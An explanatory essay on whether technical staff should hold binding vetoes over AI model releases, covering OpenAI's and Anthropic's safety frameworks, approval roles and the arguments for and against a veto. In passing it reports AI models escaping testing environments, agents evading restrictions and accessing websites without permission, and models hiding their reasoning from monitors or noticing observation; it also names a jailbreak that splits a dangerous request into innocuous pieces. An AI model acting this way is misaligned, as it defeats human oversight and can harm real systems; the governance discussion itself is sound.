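# Should technical staff hold binding veto power over AI model releases?

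## What a binding veto is and how an AI model gets released

A binding veto is the power to block a decision until the objector withdraws the objection or someone uses an override set out in the rules beforehand. In an AI company, the decision is whether to release a new model, which means making it available to people outside the company through an app, an interface that other firms build on, or a file that anyone can download. Technical staff, the employees who build, test or secure a model, look for dangers before a release, but executives usually decide whether it happens. The dispute is about whether technical staff should hold a binding veto over that decision.

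Most large developers explain how they make this decision in a safety framework, a published set of rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September, called its Responsible Scaling Policy. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar documents, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and the approach also shaped laws in California, New York and the European Union.

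Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which describe things a model might be able to do that would call for stronger protection. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model that could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon is rated High and needs adequate safeguards before release. At the next level, Critical, a model might help an expert create a new kind of threat, and it needs safeguards even during development. Some companies treat thresholds as tripwires that mean "do not release", while others attach required safeguards to each level (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026).

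### From training to launch

Research engineers first train the model on very large amounts of text. They then refine it, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the good attempts. Many of those tasks now involve writing and running code, so the engineers try to keep the model inside a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxing as the main protection at the research stage.

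The company's own staff and systems then start using the model, which is called internal deployment. This can happen before a release or without one, and the use can be heavy. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes two unreleased successors to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and staff were already relying on the stronger one to write software and automate engineering work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers a review before internal deployment. Across the industry, Ziosi and colleagues found that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on releases, although the most advanced systems often go into internal use first.

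Safety researchers test the model during these stages and again before launch. At OpenAI, every model the framework covers goes through automated tests. Where the company wants more evidence, it adds slower "deep dives", such as having experts try to make the model misbehave or running studies in a biology laboratory. The testers use a version that rarely refuses requests and give it the best available tools, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better way to draw out the model's abilities. The automated test results go into a Capabilities Report.

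A test result can change what a release requires. OpenAI first judged that its model Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. After more evaluations, it concluded on September 1, 2026 that Astra did reach that level, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this finding obliged the company to build stronger safeguards.

Outsiders cannot always tell who runs these tests. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's reply that the team still exists. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors working inside the company. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces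 six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

Meanwhile, engineers build the safeguards. Anthropic's policy page (2026) includes an October 2024 plan with four layers: limits on who gets which kind of access; classifiers, which are smaller AI models that scan requests and answers as they appear and block the dangerous ones; slower, more in-depth monitoring of conversations; and a rapid response to new jailbreaks, the tricks users find to get around the protections. OpenAI puts its evidence on safeguards in a Safeguards Report, which lists the measures against each way the model could cause severe harm and estimates the remaining risk.

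The developer then decides whether to release the model, often at a go/no-go meeting. Reviewers who have read the reports can recommend launch, more testing, stronger safeguards or a narrower release. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. Some developers also prepare a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. Ziosi and colleagues caution that a safety case cannot rule out risks nobody has thought of and may create false confidence.

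At launch, the company opens access to the model and publishes a system card, a public report on the model, its testing and its safeguards. Anthropic issues a system card with each model release and a broader risk report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Because the card comes out with the model, most outsiders see the evidence only after the company has decided to release it.

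After launch, monitoring teams look for misuse with automated detectors and human review, and response teams investigate and contain incidents. A company can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) people have already downloaded. Initial approval therefore does not cover every later decision. Under OpenAI's framework, releasing the weights of an existing model or letting customers retrain it can call for a new review.

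### Five degrees of authority

Suppose a tester at an AI company finds a serious flaw two days before a model's launch. The model fully answers a dangerous request when the tester splits it into harmless-looking pieces, and the classifiers fail to detect this. Whether the launch goes ahead as planned depends on how much authority the tester has.

1. The tester may advise. The tester writes to the manager in charge of the launch, who may or may not reply. The launch goes ahead unless somebody senior changes course.
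2. The company must consult the tester. Executives cannot close the go/no-go meeting until they have heard the finding. They can then reject it and launch on time.
3. The tester must sign. The launch form has a line for the tester's name, and without that name the model stays where it is. Executives can try to persuade the tester, or look for another qualified employee willing to sign.
4. Only a named person can override the tester, and only on the record. The objection stops the launch. The chief executive, say, may still proceed, but has to write down the finding and the reasons for going ahead, and sign the document.
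5. Nobody can override the tester. The launch waits until the tester withdraws the objection, either because engineers have fixed the flaw or because new evidence shows it to be harmless.

Advice and compulsory consultation both leave the whole decision with the executives. Compulsory consultation is an advisory review in which the decision-maker must hear the findings but may reject them. An override is a decision by a higher authority to proceed despite an objection that would otherwise have stopped the launch, so an executive who rejects advice is not overriding anything.

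A veto that a named person can override is still binding. To release the model anyway, the chief executive has to actively override the veto, and the override goes on record. How useful this is depends on who later reads the record and whether they can act on it.

A required signature is a veto if nobody else may sign, but if a manager can hand the form to a more agreeable colleague, it amounts to consultation. It also differs from a right to object when a tester runs out of time. The launch waits if it needs the tester's signature, but if it goes ahead unless someone objects, the model is released with any flaws that nobody had time to look for.

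How far any of these powers extends also depends on which dangers it covers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, covers risks that include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A tester whose veto applied only to severe harm, as the Preparedness Framework defines it, could not block a release over a flaw that might kill a hundred people.

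### Misses and false alarms

A check on releases can fail by approving an unsafe model, which is a miss, or by blocking a safe one, which is a false alarm. If the tester's trick works on the finished product, launching that product is a miss. But the trick may have worked only because the test version lacked a classifier that the finished product has, in which case holding the model back is a false alarm.

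A hypothetical example shows the tradeoff between misses (unsafe models released) and false alarms (safe models blocked). Suppose a company plans 100 releases, 10 of them unsafe. Its testers object to 8 of the unsafe models and 9 of the 90 safe ones, so more than half of their 17 objections are mistaken, even though they judged 89 of the 100 models correctly. If nobody can override the testers, all 17 releases stop, and the company ends up with 2 misses and 9 false alarms. If executives can override them and reject every objection, there are 10 misses and no false alarms. Executives who could reliably tell the 8 sound objections from the 9 mistaken ones would get a better result than either, so much depends on whether they can do that two days before a launch.

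Testers can also shift the balance between false alarms and misses by changing how much evidence they need before they object. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This policy leads to more false alarms but fewer misses, and reducing both at once requires better tests.

### Stopping a release, stopping internal use, stopping training

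By the time a veto over release applies, the model exists, someone could steal it, and employees may have been working with it for months. CyberScoop reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies got out of internal testing environments, and some of them broke into real systems. Even an absolute veto over release could not have prevented a break-in that happened during testing.

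Internal use and release also carry different dangers. The main worry about outside users is misuse, while the worry about use inside the company is more often misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and inside the company it would have access to the company's own code and computers. For a model with High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI's framework says the company wants protection against misuse before external deployment and against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment.

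Anthropic held models back at both points in 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough. Separately, it had delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls. A person with authority over only general release could have kept a model from the public while colleagues continued to use it without limits.

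Training is the third point at which a developer can stop work on a model. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a much faster procedure, in which monitoring software alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Technical staff therefore have a duty to stop a training run or an experiment before a breach is confirmed, but this duty gives them no say over a launch. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety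 documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

Some companies' written frameworks set conditions for halting deployment or halting development, but not both. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' documents and finds conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment, while Magic and NVIDIA had them only for halting development.

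There are three main views on who should be able to block a release. One is that technical staff should hold a binding veto. Another is that executives should decide after hearing advice from technical staff, which they can reject. The third is that the board of directors or a body outside the company should hold the veto.

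## Who can stop a model release at the AI labs now

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive makes or shares the final decision on a release, and neither company's published rules give its testers a binding veto. At OpenAI, an internal group advises the chief executive, and a board committee can intervene. Anthropic asks for approval from a second senior person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, as well as the chief executive.

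Other developers may divide these powers differently. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR lists accountability as an element that companies' policies share, but notes that each policy is unique. The arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic therefore do not show who decides at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta or xAI.

### OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI's main rules on releases are in Appendix B of its Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025). Under these rules, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company reviews each release that the framework covers and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides whether the release goes ahead and accepts any remaining risk on the company's behalf.

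The group bases its recommendation on the Capabilities Report, the Safeguards Report and the risk that other developers' models already pose. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

The group has the final word on some earlier questions. It decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear, and it approves the threat models, accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. It can also request deep dives when the automated tests leave doubts. These decisions affect how much evidence the chief executive has. A request for a long laboratory study could also delay a launch, but only for as long as executives are willing to wait.

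Under Appendix B, however, executives can make decisions without the group's participation, and the group cannot "filibuster". Its authority is therefore somewhere between advice and compulsory consultation. OpenAI expects the group to review every covered release, but an executive who is short of time can decide before the review is finished.

Executives also appoint the group's members, for one-year terms that they can renew, and its chair, who settles any disagreement within the group. OpenAI says the aim is to combine experience with fresh perspectives. But a member who repeatedly recommends against launches can be reappointed only with the support of the executives who wanted those launches.

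In the earlier example, a tester finds a flaw in the classifiers two days before launch. The finding belongs in the Safeguards Report, and the advisory group could recommend a delay because of it. The chief executive could then reject the recommendation, accept the risk and launch on time without breaking any rule in the framework.

Any OpenAI employee can report a suspected violation of the framework, and the company has committed to investigating reports and correcting the violations it confirms. But the framework allows a launch against the group's advice, so such a launch is not a violation. The tester would need a different complaint, for example that someone left the finding out of the report.

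OpenAI records the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. For major releases, the company also commits to publishing its reasons for going ahead. Appendix B does not separately require an executive who rejects a recommendation to write down why, so the decision does not count as a recorded override.

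### The board committee above OpenAI's executives

OpenAI's directors hold the strongest written power to stop one of its releases. Under Appendix B, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from executives, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that go further by letting the committee require additional safeguards, including halting a release, even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.

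Zico Kolter chairs the committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, OpenAI Group PBC. The foundation says the committee's authority over safety and security practices covers both organisations. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, so they are not fully separate.

In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. The committee seat matters most for releases. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. According to the Foundation's announcement, Christiano is a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* described the appointment as a seat on both boards.

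Christiano's appointment puts someone with direct experience of model testing among the people who can halt a launch. It does not give technical staff that power, because Christiano is a director on the committee and does not work for the executives whose decisions it reviews. Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but will take no part there in OpenAI matters or any model evaluations.

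Appendix B also does not require the committee's approval for a release, so a launch that the chief executive has approved goes ahead unless the directors intervene. They have to know about the dispute to intervene in time, but Appendix B has no step for an advisory group member or a tester to refer a rejected recommendation to the committee. In the two-day example, the directors might learn about the flaw from an executive, from an informal message or only after the launch.

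### OpenAI's "blocking" test before internal use

OpenAI has added an earlier check that sounds stricter. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3 with the release of GPT-6 Astra, lists a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" among the new protections for Astra and similar models. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. "Blocking" suggests that employees cannot use a model for ordinary work until it passes.

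*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, gives more detail from the document that OpenAI published in November. Before a model leaves its isolated research environment, OpenAI tests it for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. It also replays records of employees' coding work to see how the model tends to behave in realistic tasks. Finally, the company assesses how easily people can monitor the model, since a model that writes out its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that hides it.

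A model poses more risk when it moves from research to internal use because it gains access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before this move and again before release. The Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

The Astra overview does not identify who judges whether a model has passed the blocking evaluation, or who can approve a model that failed. Those details determine whether any employee has a veto. If the research team runs the test and no executive can waive the result, the team has a binding veto over internal use. If the chief executive can waive it, the team's authority depends on whether the waiver leaves a record. And if the team can lower the pass mark under pressure, the test may rarely block a model.

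The November document gives the advisory group the final say on whether to disclose safety incidents to the public, but not on whether to release a model. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose an incident, and the group decides if people disagree, 日本時事新聞 reports.

### Whether OpenAI's 2025 rules still apply

OpenAI wrote Appendix B before any of its models had reached the Critical level, and expected to update the framework before one did. The decision rules appear not to have changed since then. In May 2026, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework still referred readers to Appendix B for how it governs deployment.

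The May document adds that if a model's remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy it until the company has added enough protection. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records why, including the foreseeable circumstances in which that reasoning would stop being valid. OpenAI draws on the advisory group's recommendations for this record, but the document leaves the final decision with the chief executive. For European purposes, the board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, also oversees these risks.

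In August 2026 OpenAI announced it would revise its Preparedness Framework to cover training and deployment together. It still used the framework's thresholds to rate Astra in September. By the end of that month it was also working on a framework for safety documentation during training. By early December OpenAI did not appear to have published a successor to the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework.

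### Anthropic's two approvals

Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026, and centres on a periodic Risk Report. Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report. The company then asks other employees, and usually trusted outsiders, to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the draft and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting development or deployment plans. The officer is also responsible for approving the relevant deployment decisions, which matters because many releases take place between Risk Reports.

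Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closer to holding a binding veto than anyone in OpenAI's published release process. The policy describes the officer as a designated member of staff. If a release needs approval from both the officer and the chief executive, the officer can stop it by refusing. But the policy has no rule for disagreements between them, and it doesn't specify who appoints the officer or whether the chief executive could replace one who refused.

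These omissions would matter most in a serious dispute. Suppose the officer agrees with the tester about the classifiers and refuses to approve the launch. The policy could mean that the launch must wait until the officer agrees to it, or that the chief executive, as the more senior of the two, can make the determination alone. A short rule would settle this, such as one requiring both to sign and allowing only the board to remove the officer during a dispute.

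Even on the stronger reading, the veto belongs to one senior person. The tester can criticise a Risk Report during the feedback round, and the chief executive and the officer receive that criticism with the report. After they approve the report, they must promptly send it, their decision and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that Anthropic set up to choose some of its directors. The feedback reaches the directors more directly than it would under OpenAI's Appendix B, but only after the decision.

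The timing helps less when someone finds a flaw just before a launch. Anthropic does not prepare a full Risk Report for every model, but it publishes a separate analysis when it releases one significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it concludes that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it then has up to 30 days to publish the analysis. Employees could therefore be using the model for several weeks before outsiders can read about its risks.

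### When Anthropic's board and trust must approve

In most cases the board and the trust receive the decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. But both must explicitly approve the Risk Report if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on comparison with competitors. Anthropic might conclude, for instance, that a model carries serious risks but adds little to the danger because other companies already offer similar systems.

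This gives each of them something close to a veto when commercial pressure is likely to be strongest. But it depends on someone first recognising that the comparison played a major role, and the policy does not assign that judgement to the board or the trust. If the chief executive and the officer decide that the model's own safeguards justify the release, the ordinary procedure applies.

OpenAI has a similar provision that does not require the extra approvals or a board vote. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first determine that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

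The trust gained further powers in April 2026. It can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also commission a review if a report covers models that could automate AI research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone who works there.

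Outside reviewers still cannot stop a launch. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The company hopes reviews will be finished before the board and the trust consider a report, but does not require this. A critical review could embarrass Anthropic or lead it to restrict a model, but the model may already be in use by then.

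### How Anthropic's staff can report a breach

A tester who believes a launch would break the policy can file a report, anonymously if they prefer. Staff can choose who receives it, and the choices must include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. In March 2026 Anthropic published an expanded procedure that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

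Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, correct any breach it confirms and protect the person who reported it from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly summary of reports, including those that investigators did not confirm, and is told sooner about confirmed breaches that pose a material safety risk. These protections are useful, but the policy's governance section does not suspend a launch during an investigation, so with two days left, the model could be released before the investigator has finished reviewing the test results.

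Staff also need information before they can object. Anthropic shares complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. Until July 2026, everyone in the second group was supposed to receive the complete version. Anthropic attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. As a result, fewer people can check the full evidence behind a decision.

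If the internal routes fail, an employee may want to speak publicly. Anthropic has committed not to use non-disparagement agreements (contracts that forbid criticism of a company) in ways that would discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns. Confidentiality obligations could still limit what they can reveal.

The table sets out the powers at both companies.

| Decision | Who reviews | Who decides | Who can overrule | Does any employee hold a binding veto? |
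|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: release | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | The board can reverse the decision; its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | No |
| OpenAI: internal use of Astra-class models | Staff who run the blocking alignment evaluation; the advisory group may check | Not named in the Astra overview | Safety and Security Committee has oversight | Unclear, because the overview does not name who can waive a failed test |
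| Anthropic: release under the ordinary procedure | Internal experts, with staff feedback | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, through its general authority over the chief executive | Possibly the Responsible Scaling Officer, but there is no rule for a disagreement |
| Anthropic: decision that relies heavily on comparison with competitors | Internal experts, with staff feedback | Chief executive and officer, with the approval of the board and the trust | The board or the trust can refuse approval | Same as for an ordinary release |

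### Who can change the rules

A company can weaken a veto based on its safety framework by rewriting the framework. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, which goes through the same process as a release decision. The chief executive therefore decides on both the rules and the releases they govern, although the board can reverse either decision. The Safety and Security Committee oversees material changes to the separate Frontier Governance Framework.

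Anthropic requires more people to agree. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

The need for board approval did not prevent Anthropic from making a large change to its safety policy in February 2026. In earlier versions, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace.

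Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or is about to have a model that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay such a model if all competitors at that level have strong protections and its own fall short. Otherwise, it can still choose to pause, and says it would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer.

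A lab's release policy affects what the tester can achieve by reporting a breach. If the policy forbids release without adequate safeguards, the tester can argue that the classifier flaw makes the launch a violation. But if it lets executives weigh risks against benefits, the flaw may be only one factor in a decision they are entitled to make.

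## The case for giving technical staff a binding veto

At OpenAI, a tester who finds a serious flaw has to persuade the chief executive, who also has to answer for any delay, to postpone the release. A binding veto would let the tester block the release until the people who want to launch persuaded the tester to allow it.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued for a binding veto in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* in 2023, when OpenAI published the first version of its framework. Under that version, the Preparedness team tested models, the Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, leadership decided, and the board could reverse the decision. Mowshowitz objected that deciding to proceed was no harder than deciding to halt. He wanted all four groups to sign off on any risky deployment, and on continuing development past a checkpoint. Each group would also have a "big red button" to halt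 work in an emergency until people had time to think. A group could still approve a decision it disagreed with, and leadership would still make the reasonable calls.

Soon afterwards, Akash suggested a narrower version in *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: Praise & Recommendations*, with vetoes for the chair of the Safety Advisory Group and the head of the Preparedness team. Akash thought an unacceptably high chance of catastrophe in either person's view was a good reason not to go ahead, even if the chief executive believed the model was safe. OpenAI adopted neither proposal, and leadership kept the final decision in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

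Requiring more signatures lets fewer unsafe models through but blocks more safe ones. In the earlier hypothetical example, testers failed to object to 2 of 10 unsafe models and objected to 9 of 90 safe ones. If four groups had those error rates and judged independently, about 1 in 600 unsafe models would get all four signatures, but about 31 of the 90 safe models would be blocked. Real groups would read the same test reports and make some of the same mistakes, so both effects would be smaller.

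*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) makes the most detailed recent argument. By its definition, a person controls an AI system only if they can spot a serious problem, contest the decision, halt the system and reverse course, and if they stand to lose something by failing to act. Being able to warn or recommend is not enough. The paper also calls for proof that the power to stop the system works, either from actual use or from a test under independent observation, or else an honest statement that nobody has used or tested it.

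OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would not meet this definition, because it cannot stop a release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer might, if the company could show that the chief executive cannot override the officer's refusal. But Rosenbacke and colleagues would give the power to stop a release to an independently funded supervisor working inside the lab, rather than to its ordinary staff. Their argument therefore supports a binding veto more clearly than a staff veto. Three of the four researchers disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review.

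### What testers know

Testers see the evidence first, and they know things that may never reach a report. In the two-day example, the tester knows how many attempts the trick took, whether it worked on other dangerous requests and what they didn't have time to try. The chief executive may see only a paragraph about the trick.

Some of this knowledge is becoming harder to pass on. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam said in September that models can increasingly tell when someone is watching, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026). A tester who has spent weeks with such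 a model may have good reasons to distrust a clean test result but find them difficult to quantify.

However, the people who see the evidence first do not always understand it. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic in May 2026. The traffic came from AI agents that had got around their restrictions, but the engineers did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A veto would not have helped them in the meantime, since they did not yet know how serious the problem was. It would also be little use against a model that had deceived its testers.

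The testers' knowledge is mainly a reason to improve the advice executives get. A company could let testers brief the chief executive directly, or give them more time before a launch. Their knowledge justifies a veto only if the executive cannot judge the advice or has a motive to discount it.

### Commercial pressure on executives

Executives have a motive to release a model despite technical staff's concerns, because they are responsible for revenue and for keeping up with competitors. More detailed advice would not remove that pressure. The pressure is a better argument for a veto than executives' lack of information, since it justifies taking part of the decision away from them even when they are well informed.

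By late 2026 some staff no longer trusted executives to resist the pressure. More than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees did not believe the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

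OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security. It also argued that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. After Anthropic's stock market debut in November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised not to give in to pressure from business or politicians, The New Voice of Ukraine reported.

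The Axios report is good evidence of a serious disagreement, but it does not show how common the employees' view is, because its sources were people familiar with the debates, not a representative sample of staff. It also does not describe a case in which executives released a model that its testers had tried to stop.

Jacob Coxon, who worked on the first stage of model training, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote publicly that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed, according to the Associated Press's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

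Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, also replied that Coxon was correct. He personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

Coxon was not asking for a staff veto, though. Coxon thought private companies should not be making these decisions alone (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). A former OpenAI safety lead also looked outside the companies, calling for regulation like that of nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy" in model releases (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

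Coxon also said that researchers at these companies can see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. Researchers who think this way might not use a veto even if they had one.

Testers also face commercial pressure. They may own shares in the company or have a manager who wants the launch to go ahead. So this argument supports a veto held by someone independent of the executives, and it supports a staff veto only if the company also protects the holder's job and pay.

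Some safety advocates have asked for protections without a veto. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) called on labs to publish how they decide whether to scale up their models and to give whistleblowers much stronger protection. Stronger protection would make it safer for a tester to expose a bad decision, but the model might be in public use before anyone acted on the complaint.

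### Advice just before a launch

When a tester finds a flaw two days before a launch, the company may already have promised the model to customers and reserved the computers to run it. A delay has a definite cost that week, while the flaw may never hurt anyone, so an executive can easily decide that the tester's warning is one more risk to accept. Supporters of a veto say advice is weakest at this point. Zvi gave the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost after a launch that its engineers could advise against but not veto.

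Technical staff can sometimes delay a release through advice alone. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Executives held it back even though the researchers had no binding veto under OpenAI's published rules.

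The timing makes it hard to draw a general lesson from this case. OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without permission. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the next day. Ignoring its researchers would have been unusually risky with that much attention on the company, and they might get a different answer when there is less.

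If the main problem is a lack of time, a temporary stop could solve it. The tester could have the power to delay the launch for two weeks, much as Zvi's red button would halt work until people could consider the problem properly. Engineers could use that time to find out whether the trick works on the finished product, and executives could then decide with better evidence. Supporters of a permanent veto also need to show that executives would still make bad decisions with enough time.

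### How a veto could change earlier decisions

A veto can also matter when nobody uses it. If the launch team knows that a tester can stop the release, it has a reason to involve testers months earlier and ask what would satisfy them. Engineers might then fix the flaw in the classifiers long before the go/no-go meeting. If testers can only advise, the team can leave the problem until the end and hope the chief executive accepts the risk.

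Rosenbacke and colleagues cite research on regulation, which finds that mild measures work better if stronger ones might follow. "A warning has little force if recipients know an order will never follow," they write. They therefore think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is a better measure of a veto than how often someone uses it.

Supporters of a veto cite the devil's advocate, an official whom the Catholic Church paid for four centuries to argue against every candidate for sainthood. The Church abolished the office in its old form in 1983, and Pope John Paul II canonised more saints than his predecessors of the previous five centuries combined. Removing the official opponent may have raised approvals, although the pope's own wish to name more saints could also explain the increase. But the devil's advocate did not have the final say, so the example better supports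 having someone argue against each release than giving that person a veto.

Supporters of a binding veto use a banking example to explain why a company should test its power to stop a release. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had raised concerns about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. A launch team has little reason to change its plans for a veto it expects nobody to use.

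This argument for a staff veto depends more than the others on the veto being binding. Letting executives override staff on the record might have a similar effect if they were reluctant to put their names to an override. The launch team might also try to weaken a veto, for example by giving testers less time or showing them less of the evidence.

### Who is responsible for a release

If a release needs a tester's signature, investigators can later find out who approved it, and a tester who refuses to sign can explain why. Without a clear rule about who signs, each member of a committee can say the decision was up to the others.

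However, a company doesn't need a veto to record who is responsible for a decision. It could require the chief executive to write down why they rejected a recommendation. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the public to know who made the decision and who overrode any warning. They would keep the names of people who challenged the decision confidential, so that junior staff could object without being punished.

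Putting a tester's name on each release could also make the tester too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that people with too much personal exposure choose whichever decision is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. A tester who would be blamed for a dangerous release but not for an unnecessary delay has a similar reason to block safe models.

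### Which employees would hold the veto

Technical staff do not all agree. Some insiders in Mills' report thought researchers could solve the problem of controlling advanced models, while others wanted companies to stop training new ones. If every employee had a veto, one person who opposed all new models could block every release. This is a good reason to give the power to a team, as Zvi proposed, or to a few named people, as Akash suggested.

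A reader replying to Akash's post raised another problem with choosing named people, which is that a veto changes who gets the job. Executives might accept a cautious, independent expert as an adviser but prefer someone more agreeable for a role that could stop a launch. Suppose the expert, as an adviser, would notice 8 of 10 unsafe models and persuade executives to hold back 5. A more agreeable person who noticed only 3 would prevent fewer unsafe releases, even with a veto.

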